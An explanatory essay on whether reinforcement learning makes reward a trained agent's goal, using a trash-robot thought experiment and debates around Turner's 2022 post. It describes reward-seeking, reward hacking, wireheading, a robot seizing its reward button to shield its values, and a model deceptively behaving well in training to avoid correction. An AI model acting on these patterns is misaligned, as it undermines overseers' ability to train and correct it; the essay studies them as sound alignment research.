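# Weak and strong readings of the claim that reward is not the optimization target

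## What does reward do in reinforcement learning, and what was the claim about it?

Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for training computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program scores what it did, and a training algorithm uses the score, usually called the reward, to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use it to train robots to move and websites to choose advertisements, and it has become a standard late stage in training language models. The word "reward" suggests that the system wants the score, and some people who write about advanced AI take this for granted.

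In July 2022, Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training by reward does not, in general, produce a system that pursues reward. Turner works on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, and published the essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of that work appears. If capable systems did come to want reward, one of them might seize the device or program that hands it out. If they do not, much of the worry about that scenario is mistaken. The title became a slogan, and people have argued ever since about whether it is true, false or trivial. Reward does less inside the training process than the word implies, and knowing what it does helps explain why all three verdicts are possible.

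### A robot and a button

For example, a robot might be trained to put trash in a bin. A person watches it and presses a button whenever a piece of trash goes in. Each press sends the number 1 to the computer that runs the training. When the person doesn't press the button, the computer receives 0.

The robot is the agent, and its environment is everything it deals with, including the room, the trash, the person and the button. The policy is the part of the agent that picks actions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, describes it as a function that takes the agent's internal state (a running summary of what the agent has observed) and returns an action. In the robot it would be a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. The policy remains after training ends, so the engineers can unplug the button and ship the robot,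 and the network will keep turning images into movements. The training algorithm is a separate program that runs alongside the policy during training and changes its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine how it behaves.

Reward is the number that the training process assigns to what the agent did, here 1 or 0. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end. For example, it might start when the robot enters a littered room and end when the floor is clear or five minutes have passed, after which someone litters the room again. The return is the total reward over an episode, or over what remains of it. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Murphy calculates that with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a robot that takes longer to reach the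 bin gets a slightly lower return.

Murphy states the agent's goal as textbooks usually do, which is to choose a policy so as "to maximize the sum of expected rewards". This is a fine description of the training problem but an odd one of the robot in the room, because the training algorithm chooses the policy and the robot runs whatever policy it currently has. The word "agent" covers both the thing that acts and the procedure that improves it, so readers can mistake a true statement about the procedure for one about the thing that acts without noticing.

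Two more distinctions come up throughout the dispute. The first is between model-free and model-based learning, which *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines. A model-free method learns how to act without learning to predict what will happen next. A model-free trash robot becomes more likely to repeat the movements that came before button presses. A model-based method learns to predict what will happen next and uses those predictions to work out how to act. A model-based trash robot could predict the results of several movements, including whether each leads to a button press, and compare them before making any of the movements.

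The other distinction is between terminal and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. For example, a robot might pursue button presses because its owners scrap robots with low scores. Designers can confuse the two when they write a reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each action gets. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the reward function gives reward for a step on the way to the goal, and the agent loops endlessly at that step.

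### One update, worked through

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods (a note added in 2023 says so explicitly). These are model-free methods that make sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The oldest well-known one is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. PPO, a later relative, is common in the training of language models. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a recent textbook, the result behind REINFORCE underlies almost all algorithms that optimize a policy directly. It is this:

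∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and J(θ) for the average return that a policy with those parameters would earn over many episodes. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises a quantity fastest. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action a it took at step t, in the situation s it was in, and log is the natural logarithm. Σₜ adds up the steps of an episode, G is the return of that episode, and E is an average over the episodes that the policy generates. Nobody can compute that average exactly. So the algorithm runs an episode, or a batch of them, and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that the sample indicates:

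θ ← θ + α · G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The new symbol α is the step size, which the engineers choose.

In a simpler case, the robot sees one piece of trash, either bins it or leaves it, and the episode ends. It has one parameter, θ, and it bins the trash with probability p = sigmoid(θ), which is 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at 0, so p = 0.5. For this policy, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p if the robot bins the trash and −p if it leaves it. If the robot bins the trash, the person presses the button for a reward of 1, and the step size is 1, then θ becomes 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and p rises to about 0.62. If the same thing happens again, θ goes to about 0.88 and p to about 0.71. The steps get smaller as binning the trash becomes more likely. If the robot had instead left the trash the first time and earned 0, the update would have been 0 × (−0.5) = 0, and θ would not have changed.

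In this calculation, reward only multiplies the update. The policy π takes the situation s, and the person presses the button after the action, so the reward is not an input to the policy. Engineers can feed past rewards into the network, but the method does not require it. The formula also has no term for what the network represents, believes or aims at, so it would apply equally to a network that tracked trash, one that tracked the person's thumb, and a lookup table that tracked nothing.

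Even the multiplier is usually something other than the raw reward. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for a product, and its middle factor is what Williams calls "offset reinforcement", the reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the action just taken; a running average of past rewards is a common choice. Its effect on the robot's first update, with θ = 0 and a step size of 1, looks like this:

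| Baseline | Change in θ if the robot bins the trash (reward 1) | Change in θ if it leaves it (reward 0) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

In the last row, the robot learns nothing from earning the full reward but a good deal from earning zero. The average update is the same in every row. This is an instance of a theorem in Williams's paper that the average update points in a direction that raises expected reward, whatever the baseline. So in one sense, training clearly does optimize reward. It increases expected return, and Murphy notes that for many common kinds of policy it provably reaches a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters helps. Nobody in the dispute denies this, but they disagree about what this process instills in the policy.

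The formula settles little about that, as an example with two inputs shows. The robot's first input is 1 when there is trash in view, its second is 1 when the wall is blue, and each has its own weight. Williams's rule changes each weight by step size × reward × (action − p) × input, where the action is 1 for binning and 0 for leaving, and p is the probability of binning. Both weights start at zero. The robot bins a piece of trash in a blue room and earns 1, and both weights go to 0.5. In blue rooms with trash, p is now about 0.73, and in white rooms with trash it is 0.62. The rule gave the wall as much credit as the trash because both inputs were 1. Only further episodes, in rooms of other colours or rooms without trash, could make the two weights differ.

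The wall's weight was zero when the robot acted, so the wall had no influence on the decision that earned the reward, but the update gave it some. The essay had first described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew that description as not true in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which fits the arithmetic here. The numbers would have been the same if the second input had been "the button is in view" instead of "the wall is blue". The formula doesn't give the robot a special interest in the button, but it doesn't rule one out.

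People who train models seldom talk this way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that earns some reward for putting its answer in a box and some for getting the answer right. The problems are too hard for the model, and its format score climbs to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. The book concludes that "the model optimizes the thing you measured, not the thing you meant". That is sound advice for an engineer who has to fix the reward function. But the update rule would produce the same two curves even if the model were not pursuing reward. Boxed answers appeared among the model's samples, earned reward and became more frequent. Correct answers hardly ever appeared, so training had almost no correct answers to reinforce. The curves don't show whether the trained model has any attitude towards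 its score.

### What Turner claimed

Turner's essay argues against the expectation that reward will be "the optimization target of really smart learned policies". It opens with a sentence from *Reinforcement learning: An introduction*, the field's standard textbook, which defines the subject as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In a footnote, Turner includes the textbook's authors among those who hold this expectation. An appendix quotes similar sentences, including one from the survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore that describes the agent's task as finding the policy that earns the most reinforcement over the long run. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, had already attributed such phrases to sloppy talk. Turner thinks that in many cases they express a false belief, and reports having held it through a PhD on the theory of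 reinforcement learning.

The quotations are rather weak evidence of what the field believed. Each can be read as a statement of the training problem, like Murphy's, and in that case it is not a prediction about what a finished policy will pursue. Turner's own testimony is better evidence that the confusion exists, since a specialist can at least vouch for one case.

Turner expects training not to produce what he calls a "reward optimizer", an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. His example is a person who would rather have the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. The test for the trash robot would be to put the button within its reach while there is trash on the floor and see whether it presses the button and leaves the trash, then unplug the button and see whether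 it still cleans up. A robot that reliably chooses the button press over cleaning the floor is a reward optimizer. Turner adds that it would be one even if it contained no explicit representation of reward and ran no search for ways to get it, so the definition is about an agent's choices, not its inner workings. Ordinary training may never offer those choices. As long as the button is pressed whenever the robot bins a piece of trash, and at no other time, a reward optimizer behaves the same as a robot that cares only about clean floors.

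The claim that reward is not the optimization target has two senses. The first is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". This is a prediction about trained systems, and it could turn out to be false.

The second sense concerns what a reward function is. Turner describes it as a schedule of reinforcement, in which reward chisels "cognitive grooves" into the network. He writes that most practitioners instead treat it as a sort of utility function that rates how good outcomes are, such as having the trash put away, and he thinks this is usually a mistake. He concludes that reward does not express how good anything is and is "not an optimization target at all".

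The baseline table partly supports this second claim and partly counts against it. Depending on the baseline, a reward of 1 moved θ by a half, by a quarter or not at all, which fits poorly with the idea that the number measures how good a clean floor is. But the average change was the same for every baseline, and it depends on the difference between the reward for binning and the reward for leaving. A utility function encodes exactly this kind of difference, since adding the same constant to every outcome doesn't change how it ranks actions either. So reward does rank the robot's actions for the purposes of training. Turner's narrower point, that the trained network need not contain or use that ranking, is better supported.

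A thought experiment with the robot and its button connects the two senses. Turner proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose the robot has become clever enough to know that pressing the button triggers an update, which would make it more likely to press again. Turner argues that it will not press the button in order to get the updater, because its training has strengthened thoughts about trash and never thoughts about getting the updater. In a footnote, his collaborator Quintin Pope observes that the robot might still want control of the button to protect its present values from change, which would be seeking power rather than reward.

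This argument assumes that thoughts about reward were not already influencing the robot's behaviour when it was rewarded. Turner acknowledges this, and says that a person who thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" before each bite will drift towards caring about reward for its own sake. Support for the assumption has to come from facts about the network, such as what it represented before training began and which of its inputs went along with reward, because the update formula does not supply it. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet analysed what happens when the network starts out as a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and scores before reinforcement learning begins.

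It is also hard to tell how much Turner meant to assert. "Intrinsically and primarily" allows for a good deal of reward-seeking, and he expects intelligent agents to have secondary, weaker values around reward. He grants that reward can be an agent's optimization target, but in the same essay he uses the phrase "not an optimization target at all", and the title has no qualifier. The definition and the first sense also do not quite match. A robot that always goes for the button because its owners scrap low scorers meets the definition of a reward optimizer, yet it does not value reward intrinsically. Such a robot seems to refute the slogan under the definition, but it does not under the first sense.

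Readers of *Reward is not the optimization target* interpreted its claim differently. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected gradient descent to favour policies that choose actions for their expected reward, while Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of an earlier paper on learned goals, thought that paper already contained the basic conceptual point. Olli Järviniemi, who ranked the essay among the best of its year, praised it for attacking the idea that reward is the target by definition. He later added that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and that this is entirely compatible with the essay's point. The title can be read as at least five different claims, from a remark about definitions to a forecast that reward-seeking will hardly ever emerge, and the essay does not settle which one is meant.

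## Which separate claims does the slogan contain?

The weakest reading of the title, the definitional reading, is that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the trained policy's goal. Turner argues for it in *Reward is not the optimization target*, writing that reward does not automatically create thoughts about reward, and that the word's pleasant connotations don't show that an agent "will terminally value reward". A single trained policy that aims at something else, or at nothing, is enough to prove it. No experiment could refute it, because even if every trained policy turned out to have reward as its goal, that would be a fact about training, not a requirement of the definition.

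One commenter under the essay made the definitional reading false by changing the definition, insisting that anything that doesn't optimize reward is not a reinforcement learning agent. People can use the term that way, but an engineer with a trained network would still have to find out whether it optimizes reward.

The training-signal reading, the second of the essay's two senses, is that a reward function is a source of updates, not a statement of what is good or of the policy's goals. The claim about the policy's goals would be false if engineers could reliably infer them from the reward function. Turner allows one exception, AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that plans directly for reward. He calls it "explicitly a reward-maximizer" and doubts that any real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches it.

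The part about goodness is harder to test. An engineer who gives 1 for a binned piece of trash and 0 for anything else has written down a preference, even if the algorithm uses the number only to compute updates. Turner's view fits better with reward shaping, a practice he mentions in which engineers add reward for intermediate steps only to speed up learning. Because some reward functions do record what their designers want, the training-signal reading seems too strong as a claim about all of them. It is still sound as advice not to expect the policy to learn the designers' ranking.

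The non-optimality reading is that trained policies don't earn as much reward as some other policy would. Turner writes that "you're not going to get an outer-objective-maximizer", meaning an agent that maximizes the reward function its designers specified. Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find an optimal policy under certain conditions. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each situation is and passes high values back to the situations that lead to them, until a large reward far away affects what the agent does now. In Turner's example, an agent that meets the theorems' conditions ends up travelling to the other side of the world for a very rewarding drug. But he thinks no real agent can explore enough to meet those conditions, since an AI that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

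Trained policies that no other policy could beat on reward would refute the non-optimality reading. Training can produce such policies in toy problems small enough to solve with a table, so the claim has to be about realistic problems.

Turner probably didn't mean the title this way. Christiano agreed in his comment that policies are probably "not purely described as optimizing anything". Turner replied that he believed something like this too, but that it "wasn't actually a point I was trying to make in this post". Strictly, he was setting aside the idea that policies are bundles of habits rather than pure optimizers of anything, which differs from the idea that they get less reward than they could. The two are easy to confuse because "maximize" can mean either getting the most of something or trying to get the most of it.

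### How far the essay goes

Two bolder readings are predictions about what trained policies will try to do. The first is that reward is not usually a trained policy's primary terminal goal. The second is that training is unlikely to produce policies that seek reward to any important degree. A policy seeks reward if it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

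The essay plainly supports the reading that reward will not be an agent's main goal. Its key sentence is that agents will not "intrinsically and primarily" value their reward signal, and the heading above the argument adds "probably". This reading would be false if ordinary training usually produced policies that pursue reward for its own sake and above everything else. One such policy would not refute it, but would contradict Turner's sentence, which has an unqualified "will not".

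The unlikely-to-be-learned reading takes less to refute. It would be false if policies regularly acted for the sake of reward, even if reward were only a side interest or a means. Several lines in the essay suggest this reading. Turner writes that wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, "was never a high-probability problem" for agents trained by reinforcement learning. He sees no "strong reason to focus" on the hypothesis that AIs will be reward optimizers. The strongest of these lines is in a footnote, where he predicts that trained agents "probably won't try to strongly optimize any reward signal".

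However, none of these statements amounts to the claim that reward-seeking is unlikely to be learned. The sentence about wireheading makes an exception for cases where someone has a specific story of how thoughts about getting reward came to drive decisions, and the footnote is qualified by the word "strongly". Elsewhere Turner expects capable agents to have secondary values around reward, though he says he holds this model weakly, and he writes that "we definitely can't rule out" agents that value reward strongly. He denies only that this is "the overdetermined default outcome". He repeated in the comments that he wasn't saying an AI would not care about reward at all. Reading him as predicting that reward-seeking will hardly ever arise therefore goes beyond the text, although he made that mistake easy.

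In another footnote, Turner guesses that most people, offered either the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza or the pizza without the pleasure, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. This is odd given the rest of his argument, because he uses nearly the same choice to define a reward optimizer. If pleasure and reward were the same thing, his guess would imply that most people are reward optimizers about pizza. He doesn't think they are the same, so he isn't contradicting himself.

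### Four trash robots

Four robots that behave alike in training can show what each reading rules out.

The habit robot has no goals, only a stock of fixed routines. When something trash-shaped appears in the middle of its view, it grasps the object and carries it to the bin. The floor robot wants clean floors and works out how to get them. The approval robot wants high scores only because its owners scrap low scorers. The signal robot wants the number 1 to arrive at the training computer, and wants this for its own sake.

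During training, the person presses the button only for binned trash, and all four robots bin every piece they see, so they earn the same return. Training also does very little to turn one kind of robot into another. In the one-parameter example, the gradient for binning the trash was 1 − p. With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, a robot that bins with probability 0.99 therefore changes its parameter by only 0.01, whatever its reasons for binning. In a larger network that makes the same two-way choice, the factor 1 − p shrinks the update to every parameter.

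There are also more than four possibilities. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, at least three families of motivation can be maximally fit in training, and reward-seeking is only one of the goals that the essay's assumptions make plausible.

To tell the robots apart, the engineers have to break the link between trash, button and score. They could do it in four ways, starting with the two tests for a reward optimizer:

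- The person leaves the button on the floor and goes out. The robot has time either to press it or to bin a piece of trash, and nobody is there to reward the binning.
- The engineers unplug the button for good, and the robot knows it.
- The person again leaves the button and goes out, but the owners have promised never to scrap another robot, and the robot believes them.
- Someone removes the bottom of the bin. The person still presses the button for every piece that goes in, although it lands on the floor.

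| Robot | Button within reach | Button unplugged | Button within reach, no more scrapping | Bin without a bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Bins the trash | Bins the trash | Bins the trash | Keeps dropping trash through |
| Floor | Bins the trash | Bins the trash | Bins the trash | Looks for another container |
| Approval | Presses the button | Does nothing | Does nothing | Keeps dropping trash through |
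| Signal | Presses the button | Does nothing | Presses the button | Keeps dropping trash through |

The last two tests together separate all four, though no single test does. The first two tests give the same result for the approval robot and the signal robot.

The table also assumes that the approval robot expects its owners to look only at the score. If it expected them to inspect the floor, it would bin the trash even with the button next to the robot, and the engineers would mistake it for a floor robot. So the tests depend on what the robot believes as well as what it wants.

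Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use this dependence to study language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They start from the same problem: a model that follows its developers' intentions behaves identically to one that follows its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, as long as the intentions and the grader agree. So they train two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite things about what the grader rewards, and measure how far the copies' behaviour differs. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, whether it wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means. Applied to the robots, this definition would group the approval robot with the signal robot and exclude the other two.

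### Which readings the robots would refute

If ordinary training usually produced habit robots or floor robots, both bold predictions would be true. If it usually produced approval robots, the unlikely-to-be-learned reading would be false, but the not-the-main-goal reading would still be true, because an approval robot wants reward only to stay in service. If it usually produced signal robots, both predictions would be false.

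The definitional reading would hold even then. I think most of the training-signal reading in Turner's position would too, because the reward function would have produced the signal robots through updates, and the engineers would have had to run the tests to find out what they had made.

Turner's forecast matches none of the four robots, since he expects agents to have some weaker interest in reward. Suppose a fifth robot values each binned piece of trash at 0.8 and each button press at 0.2. Given a choice between one piece and one press, it bins the trash. But if it can press the button five times in the time it takes to bin one piece, the presses are worth 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is more than 0.8, so it presses the button instead. Clean floors are still its main goal in the sense that it values a binned piece of trash four times as much as a press. So this robot fits the not-the-main-goal reading,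 and it counts against the unlikely-to-be-learned reading if a weight of 0.2 is important. Whether it "reliably" prefers reward to the task, as Turner's definition requires, depends on how many presses the engineers let it make in the time it takes to bin one piece.

Højmark and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by treating reward-seeking as a matter of degree and as a property of a model in a given range of situations. A model might choose responses according to what pleases users in ordinary chat and reason about graders when it writes code. Words like "primarily" and "usually" are hard to apply to such a model until someone specifies the situations.

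### Which readings imply which

The unlikely-to-be-learned reading implies the not-the-main-goal reading, because a policy whose main goal is reward seeks reward to an important degree. The not-the-main-goal reading implies the definitional one, because if trained policies usually have other main goals, the definition of reinforcement learning can't guarantee that reward is their main goal. Neither inference works in reverse. The definitional reading would be true even if 99 out of 100 training runs produced a signal robot, and the approval robot shows how reward-seeking can be common without reward being any policy's terminal goal.

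The training-signal reading also implies the definitional one, because if reward only supplies updates, it does not determine what the policy wants. The bolder predictions only partly support the definitional reading. If policies usually pursue something other than reward, engineers can't assume that a policy wants reward, but the reward function may still express what its designers think is good.

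Non-optimality doesn't belong on this ladder. A signal robot with a bad camera might miss half the trash and earn half the possible reward while still aiming at reward. The floor robot earns all the possible reward in training without aiming at it. So a policy's score is not evidence of whether it aims at reward.

Whether a policy maximizes reward also depends on which situations are considered. If all four robots work equally fast, all four are optimal in training. Once the button is within reach and nobody rewards the binning, the habit robot and the floor robot fall short of the optimum because they pass up available reward. The claim that trained policies don't maximize reward may therefore be true in the room with the loose button but not in the training room.

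### Behaviour and motive

The approval robot can meet Turner's behavioural definition of a reward optimizer without valuing reward intrinsically. A robot with no motives at all can also meet it. A habit robot could have an extra routine that makes it press any red button in view before it does anything else. If the reward button is red, this robot reliably takes reward over trash. It would meet the behavioural definition if it also earned a lot of reward, even though it wants nothing. Højmark and colleagues would not count it as reward-seeking, because it has no beliefs about what anyone rewards.

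This makes the definition a poor test of the prediction it accompanies. A policy that reliably chose the button would be a reward optimizer under the definition, but an experimenter would still need to know why it chose the button. The promise to stop scrapping robots would help rule out the approval robot. The experimenter could rule out the red-button habit by painting the button blue, or by wiring the reward to a lever and letting the robot learn about the change.

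### Two later restatements

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, endorses both of Turner's senses and offers a narrower version, that running a policy trained by current methods "does not necessarily result in" a system that acts to maximize the reward function. The post calls this version more obvious than the original and somewhat less interesting. That seems right, because one counterexample is enough to prove it and it is compatible with reward-seeking in nearly every training run. It is close to the definitional reading, except that it concerns what current methods do in practice. Byrnes had suggested the same change in the comments under Turner's essay, from saying that an agent "won't" try to maximize reward to saying that it "won't necessarily" do so.

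A reader of the 2023 post doubted that it narrowed Turner's claim, and used three questions to separate the claims the slogan could contain. Does it concern the reward function used in training, or the number the AI receives? Does "maximize" mean explicitly seeking something, or only acting as though one sought it? Is the claim about current AI, or about AI at any scale? The answers combine into eight different claims. The reader took Turner to mean mainly that an AI, however capable, will not act to maximize the number it receives. For instance, it would not rewrite its reward module to output the largest possible integer. The post's restatement seemed to the reader to be about the reward function, explicit aims and current systems. The post's author conceded that it was probably not a strict narrowing, and expected both claims to hold for systems up to roughly human level, but not necessarily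 beyond.

If the reward function gives 1 for each piece of trash binned, the floor robot comes close to pursuing what the function rewards but is indifferent to the number. So the robot its designers hoped for would count against the slogan if "reward" means the function, but support it if "reward" means the number. Järviniemi complained in his review that "maximizing reward" does not seem well defined, because it could refer to several things.

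Turner has made a similar distinction. Under his forum name, TurnTrout, he considered whether some experiments on reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) showed a model optimizing for reward. He answered "Kinda, but not in the way I'm talking about", because the model was optimizing for things like passing the tests.

In December 2025, Turner listed what he saw as the essay's main claims: reward is not by definition the optimization target, reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings, and systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal. These match the definitional, training-signal and not-the-main-goal readings. He added that the essay had identified only two claims, and that he should have stated the definitional one separately because he had made it throughout. His list omits non-optimality, which fits his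 reply to Christiano. It also omits the prediction that systems are unlikely to seek reward to any important degree.

Turner has also revised the essay's boldest sentence, from the claim that reward is "not an optimization target at all" to the claim that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI". The new claim is much weaker and much easier to defend, and "automatically" qualifies it in the same way that "necessarily" qualifies the 2023 restatement.

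The list still leaves the approval robot's status unclear. The claim that trained systems "won't primarily optimize the reward signal" no longer contains the word "intrinsically", and the approval robot optimizes that signal throughout its work. Turner's fuller wording from the same month includes "for its own sake", which would exempt the robot. But he also repeated his behavioural definition of a reward optimizer unchanged, and the robot meets that definition whenever its owners look only at the score.

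## Which readings did critics call obvious or already known?

Other researchers said they already knew the readings of the title that are easiest to defend. In the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Chris van Merwijk wrote that its basic conceptual point was "entirely contained in" *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which he had written with Evan Hubinger and others. Hubinger granted that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake, but he thought it "extremely clear" that most serious ones now understood the distinction. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, told Turner that "fewer other people were making this mistake than you expect", and said this applied to people in mainstream reinforcement learning too.

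A paper can contain a point that most of its readers miss, so van Merwijk could be right even if Hubinger and Ngo were wrong. Readers can check van Merwijk's complaint against the earlier texts. Hubinger's and Ngo's complaints depend on how researchers were reasoning in 2022, which is harder to find out.

Turner had already conceded some of this in his footnotes. He wrote that he had met several alignment researchers who had absorbed the point, "perhaps not in so many words". He also credited Vladimir Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) with observing that an agent optimized by reward does not necessarily optimize for reward. Turner said his own claims went further, both about what reward is and about what trained agents will pursue. So he never presented the definitional reading as his discovery, although his title and much of his rhetoric target people who deny it.

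### The texts from 2019 and 2020

The 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and their colleagues is about training that produces a system with an objective of its own. In the paper's terms, the base objective is the one engineers train on, and the mesa-objective is the one the trained system pursues. For the trash robot, the base objective is button presses and the floor robot's mesa-objective is clean floors. Turner himself quoted a passage from the paper that describes a gap between the reward used in training and the reward an observer would reconstruct from the system's behaviour. Such a gap could not exist if trained systems pursued their reward by definition. The paper therefore assumes the definitional reading, and van Merwijk was right about this.

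It is less clear that the paper contains Turner's predictions. Hubinger said it is extremely explicit that nobody knows how to get an agent that really optimizes for a specified reward function. This does not imply that reward will rarely be an agent's main goal, because engineers who don't know how to build a reward maximizer on purpose might still build one by accident.

A trained policy also doesn't need to have an objective at all. In a later LessWrong thread, one commenter recalled making this point in a December 2019 post about a small network that learns to navigate a maze of chests and keys. Heading for the nearest key is a good way to get reward there, so the network just picks whichever move brings it closer to a key. On whether such a network optimizes anything, the commenter wrote, "Hardly, it's just applying a heuristic." The network is the same kind of example as the habit robot,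 and the post came two and a half years before Turner's essay. The commenter took the post as evidence that a few people knew the point by late 2019, but also recalled that many others rejected it then, usually objecting that humans are roughly optimizers or that AI would be different for some reason.

Mikulik's distinction between what optimizes an agent and what the agent optimizes for is probably the shortest statement of the definitional reading. Eric Drexler went a little further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In section 18, titled "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents", he writes that rewards can serve "not as sources of value to agents, but as signals that guide training". This is the part of the training-signal reading that concerns the policy's goals. Drexler limits it to current practice and allows that reward-seeking agents are sometimes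 a useful model, so he makes no forecast about more capable systems. He also separates the developers' purposes from those of the training system and the agent. The commenter who quoted him under Turner's essay inferred from this that developers can revise the reward as they go, so they may not have to get it right before one big training run.

Ngo has the best claim to have written down the training-signal reading first. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he describes the objective function as the most powerful tool designers have for shaping an agent. He says it is powerful because "samples drawn from it shape that agent's motivations and cognition", not because it defines those motivations. He also tells designers to worry less about an objective function's extreme optima, since training will never reach them. By this reasoning, the trash robot's engineers need not worry much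 about a policy that tapes down the button if the robot never gets near the button in training. Turner's advice to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize is very similar.

Turner agreed with Ngo's passage when Ngo quoted it to him, but suspected that it made the case "too mildly" to correct the enormous mistakes he saw in other people's work. He was objecting to the emphasis, and more or less conceded that the content was already there.

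In his exchange with van Merwijk, Turner said he would become less confident that his points were new if he found several earlier comments, by people he had not influenced, that clearly explained how reward "chisels" computation into a network. He could remember one, by the forum member Wei Dai. Drexler's and Ngo's texts aren't forum comments, but they predate the essay, and Ngo's sentence about samples makes nearly the same point as Turner's metaphor. By any reasonable version of this test, the definitional reading was already known by 2022, and so was the claim that a reward function does not describe the policy's goals.

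The non-optimality reading was also already known. Paul Christiano commented that people working on alignment at the AI companies already spent a lot of time discussing whether they could exploit gradient descent's failure to find the best policy.

However, these passages do not contain the other half of the training-signal reading, that a reward function does not express how good outcomes are. They also lack the prediction that reward will not be a trained agent's main goal. Ngo's claim to priority therefore covers only the weaker readings. He doubted the prediction, and said that he was aware of the essay's core claim and still disagreed with most of the essay. He argued that if everyone agrees that agents will probably come to value reward strongly as a means, that is some reason to think they might come to value it for its own sake.

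### Is a reward function an objective?

Van Merwijk also challenged the training-signal reading directly by comparing two statements. The first is that a reward function is an objective function, and the second is that it isn't. Both include the qualification that the function affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations the model already performs, and does not encode the model's own goal. Someone who accepts either statement will expect the same updates and the same trained policy. Van Merwijk asked what the denial adds, and suspected that it was just "a high-level conceptual story" on top of a mechanism that everyone accepted.

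The two sentences share a description of reinforcement that Turner withdrew in November 2022, but correcting it would change both equally. The arithmetic also supports van Merwijk, since the update is the same whatever the engineers call the number they feed into the formula.

Turner replied that calling reward an objective fails to communicate how reward works, and compared it to saying "My cake is red" when the cake is blue. He would call reward an objective only for agents that have learned to value it. He also asked where the 2019 paper had made the point about mechanism. On a skim, most of its arguments seemed to him to be about which systems training selects, and hardly any about what an update strengthens.

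The cake comparison doesn't answer the challenge, because a red cake and a blue cake look different, whereas van Merwijk's two sentences describe the same thing. He gave two reasons for using the word "objective". One can think of a learning algorithm as having an objective but making imperfect choices, and the training objective can encode a task that people have in mind. When he returned to the thread much later, he said the word is too poorly defined for the denial to be a claim about mathematics or the world.

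Van Merwijk more convincingly located the point about mechanism in the paper's account of deception. There, a system with its own goal realizes that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. The training algorithm scores the good behaviour highly and strengthens whatever produced it, including the plan to deceive. He argued that nobody could understand this account without seeing that training merely reinforces what is already going on inside the system. If reward automatically became the system's goal, the system would have no other goal to protect. Turner accepted that the paper's authors had "good implicit models" of this. Van Merwijk insisted that their understanding had been quite explicit, though he did not claim that they had communicated it well.

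Hubinger defended the terminology on different grounds. He said that reward functions often have the structure of an objective, and that anyone with access to AIXI could use a reward function to build a reward maximizer directly. Turner answered that nobody would reach general AI with AIXI or other planners with hand-coded goals. This part of the disagreement is about more than wording, because it depends on what kind of agent will use the reward function. For policy-gradient training, though, nobody in the exchange named a prediction on which the two sentences differ.

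In both sentences, van Merwijk denies that the reward function encodes the model's goal, without addressing whether it records what the designers consider good. Turner denies that it does, while van Merwijk's remark about a task that people have in mind suggests that it sometimes does. Van Merwijk seems to be right, because an engineer who gives a reward of 1 for a binned piece of trash has written down a preference.

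The other remaining issue is practical. Suppose the engineers notice that their button-presser would also reward trash that falls through a bottomless bin. An engineer who thinks of reward as an objective will want to rewrite the rule so that the highest-scoring behaviour is harmless. An engineer who thinks of it as a source of updates will first ask whether the robot ever meets a bottomless bin in training, because if it doesn't, the flaw never causes an update. Both engineers could agree with both of van Merwijk's sentences. Turner's underlying complaint is that the word "objective" leads researchers to think like the first engineer when they should think like the second. Defining "objective" won't settle whether he is right, because his claim is about how researchers think.

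### Had researchers absorbed the point?

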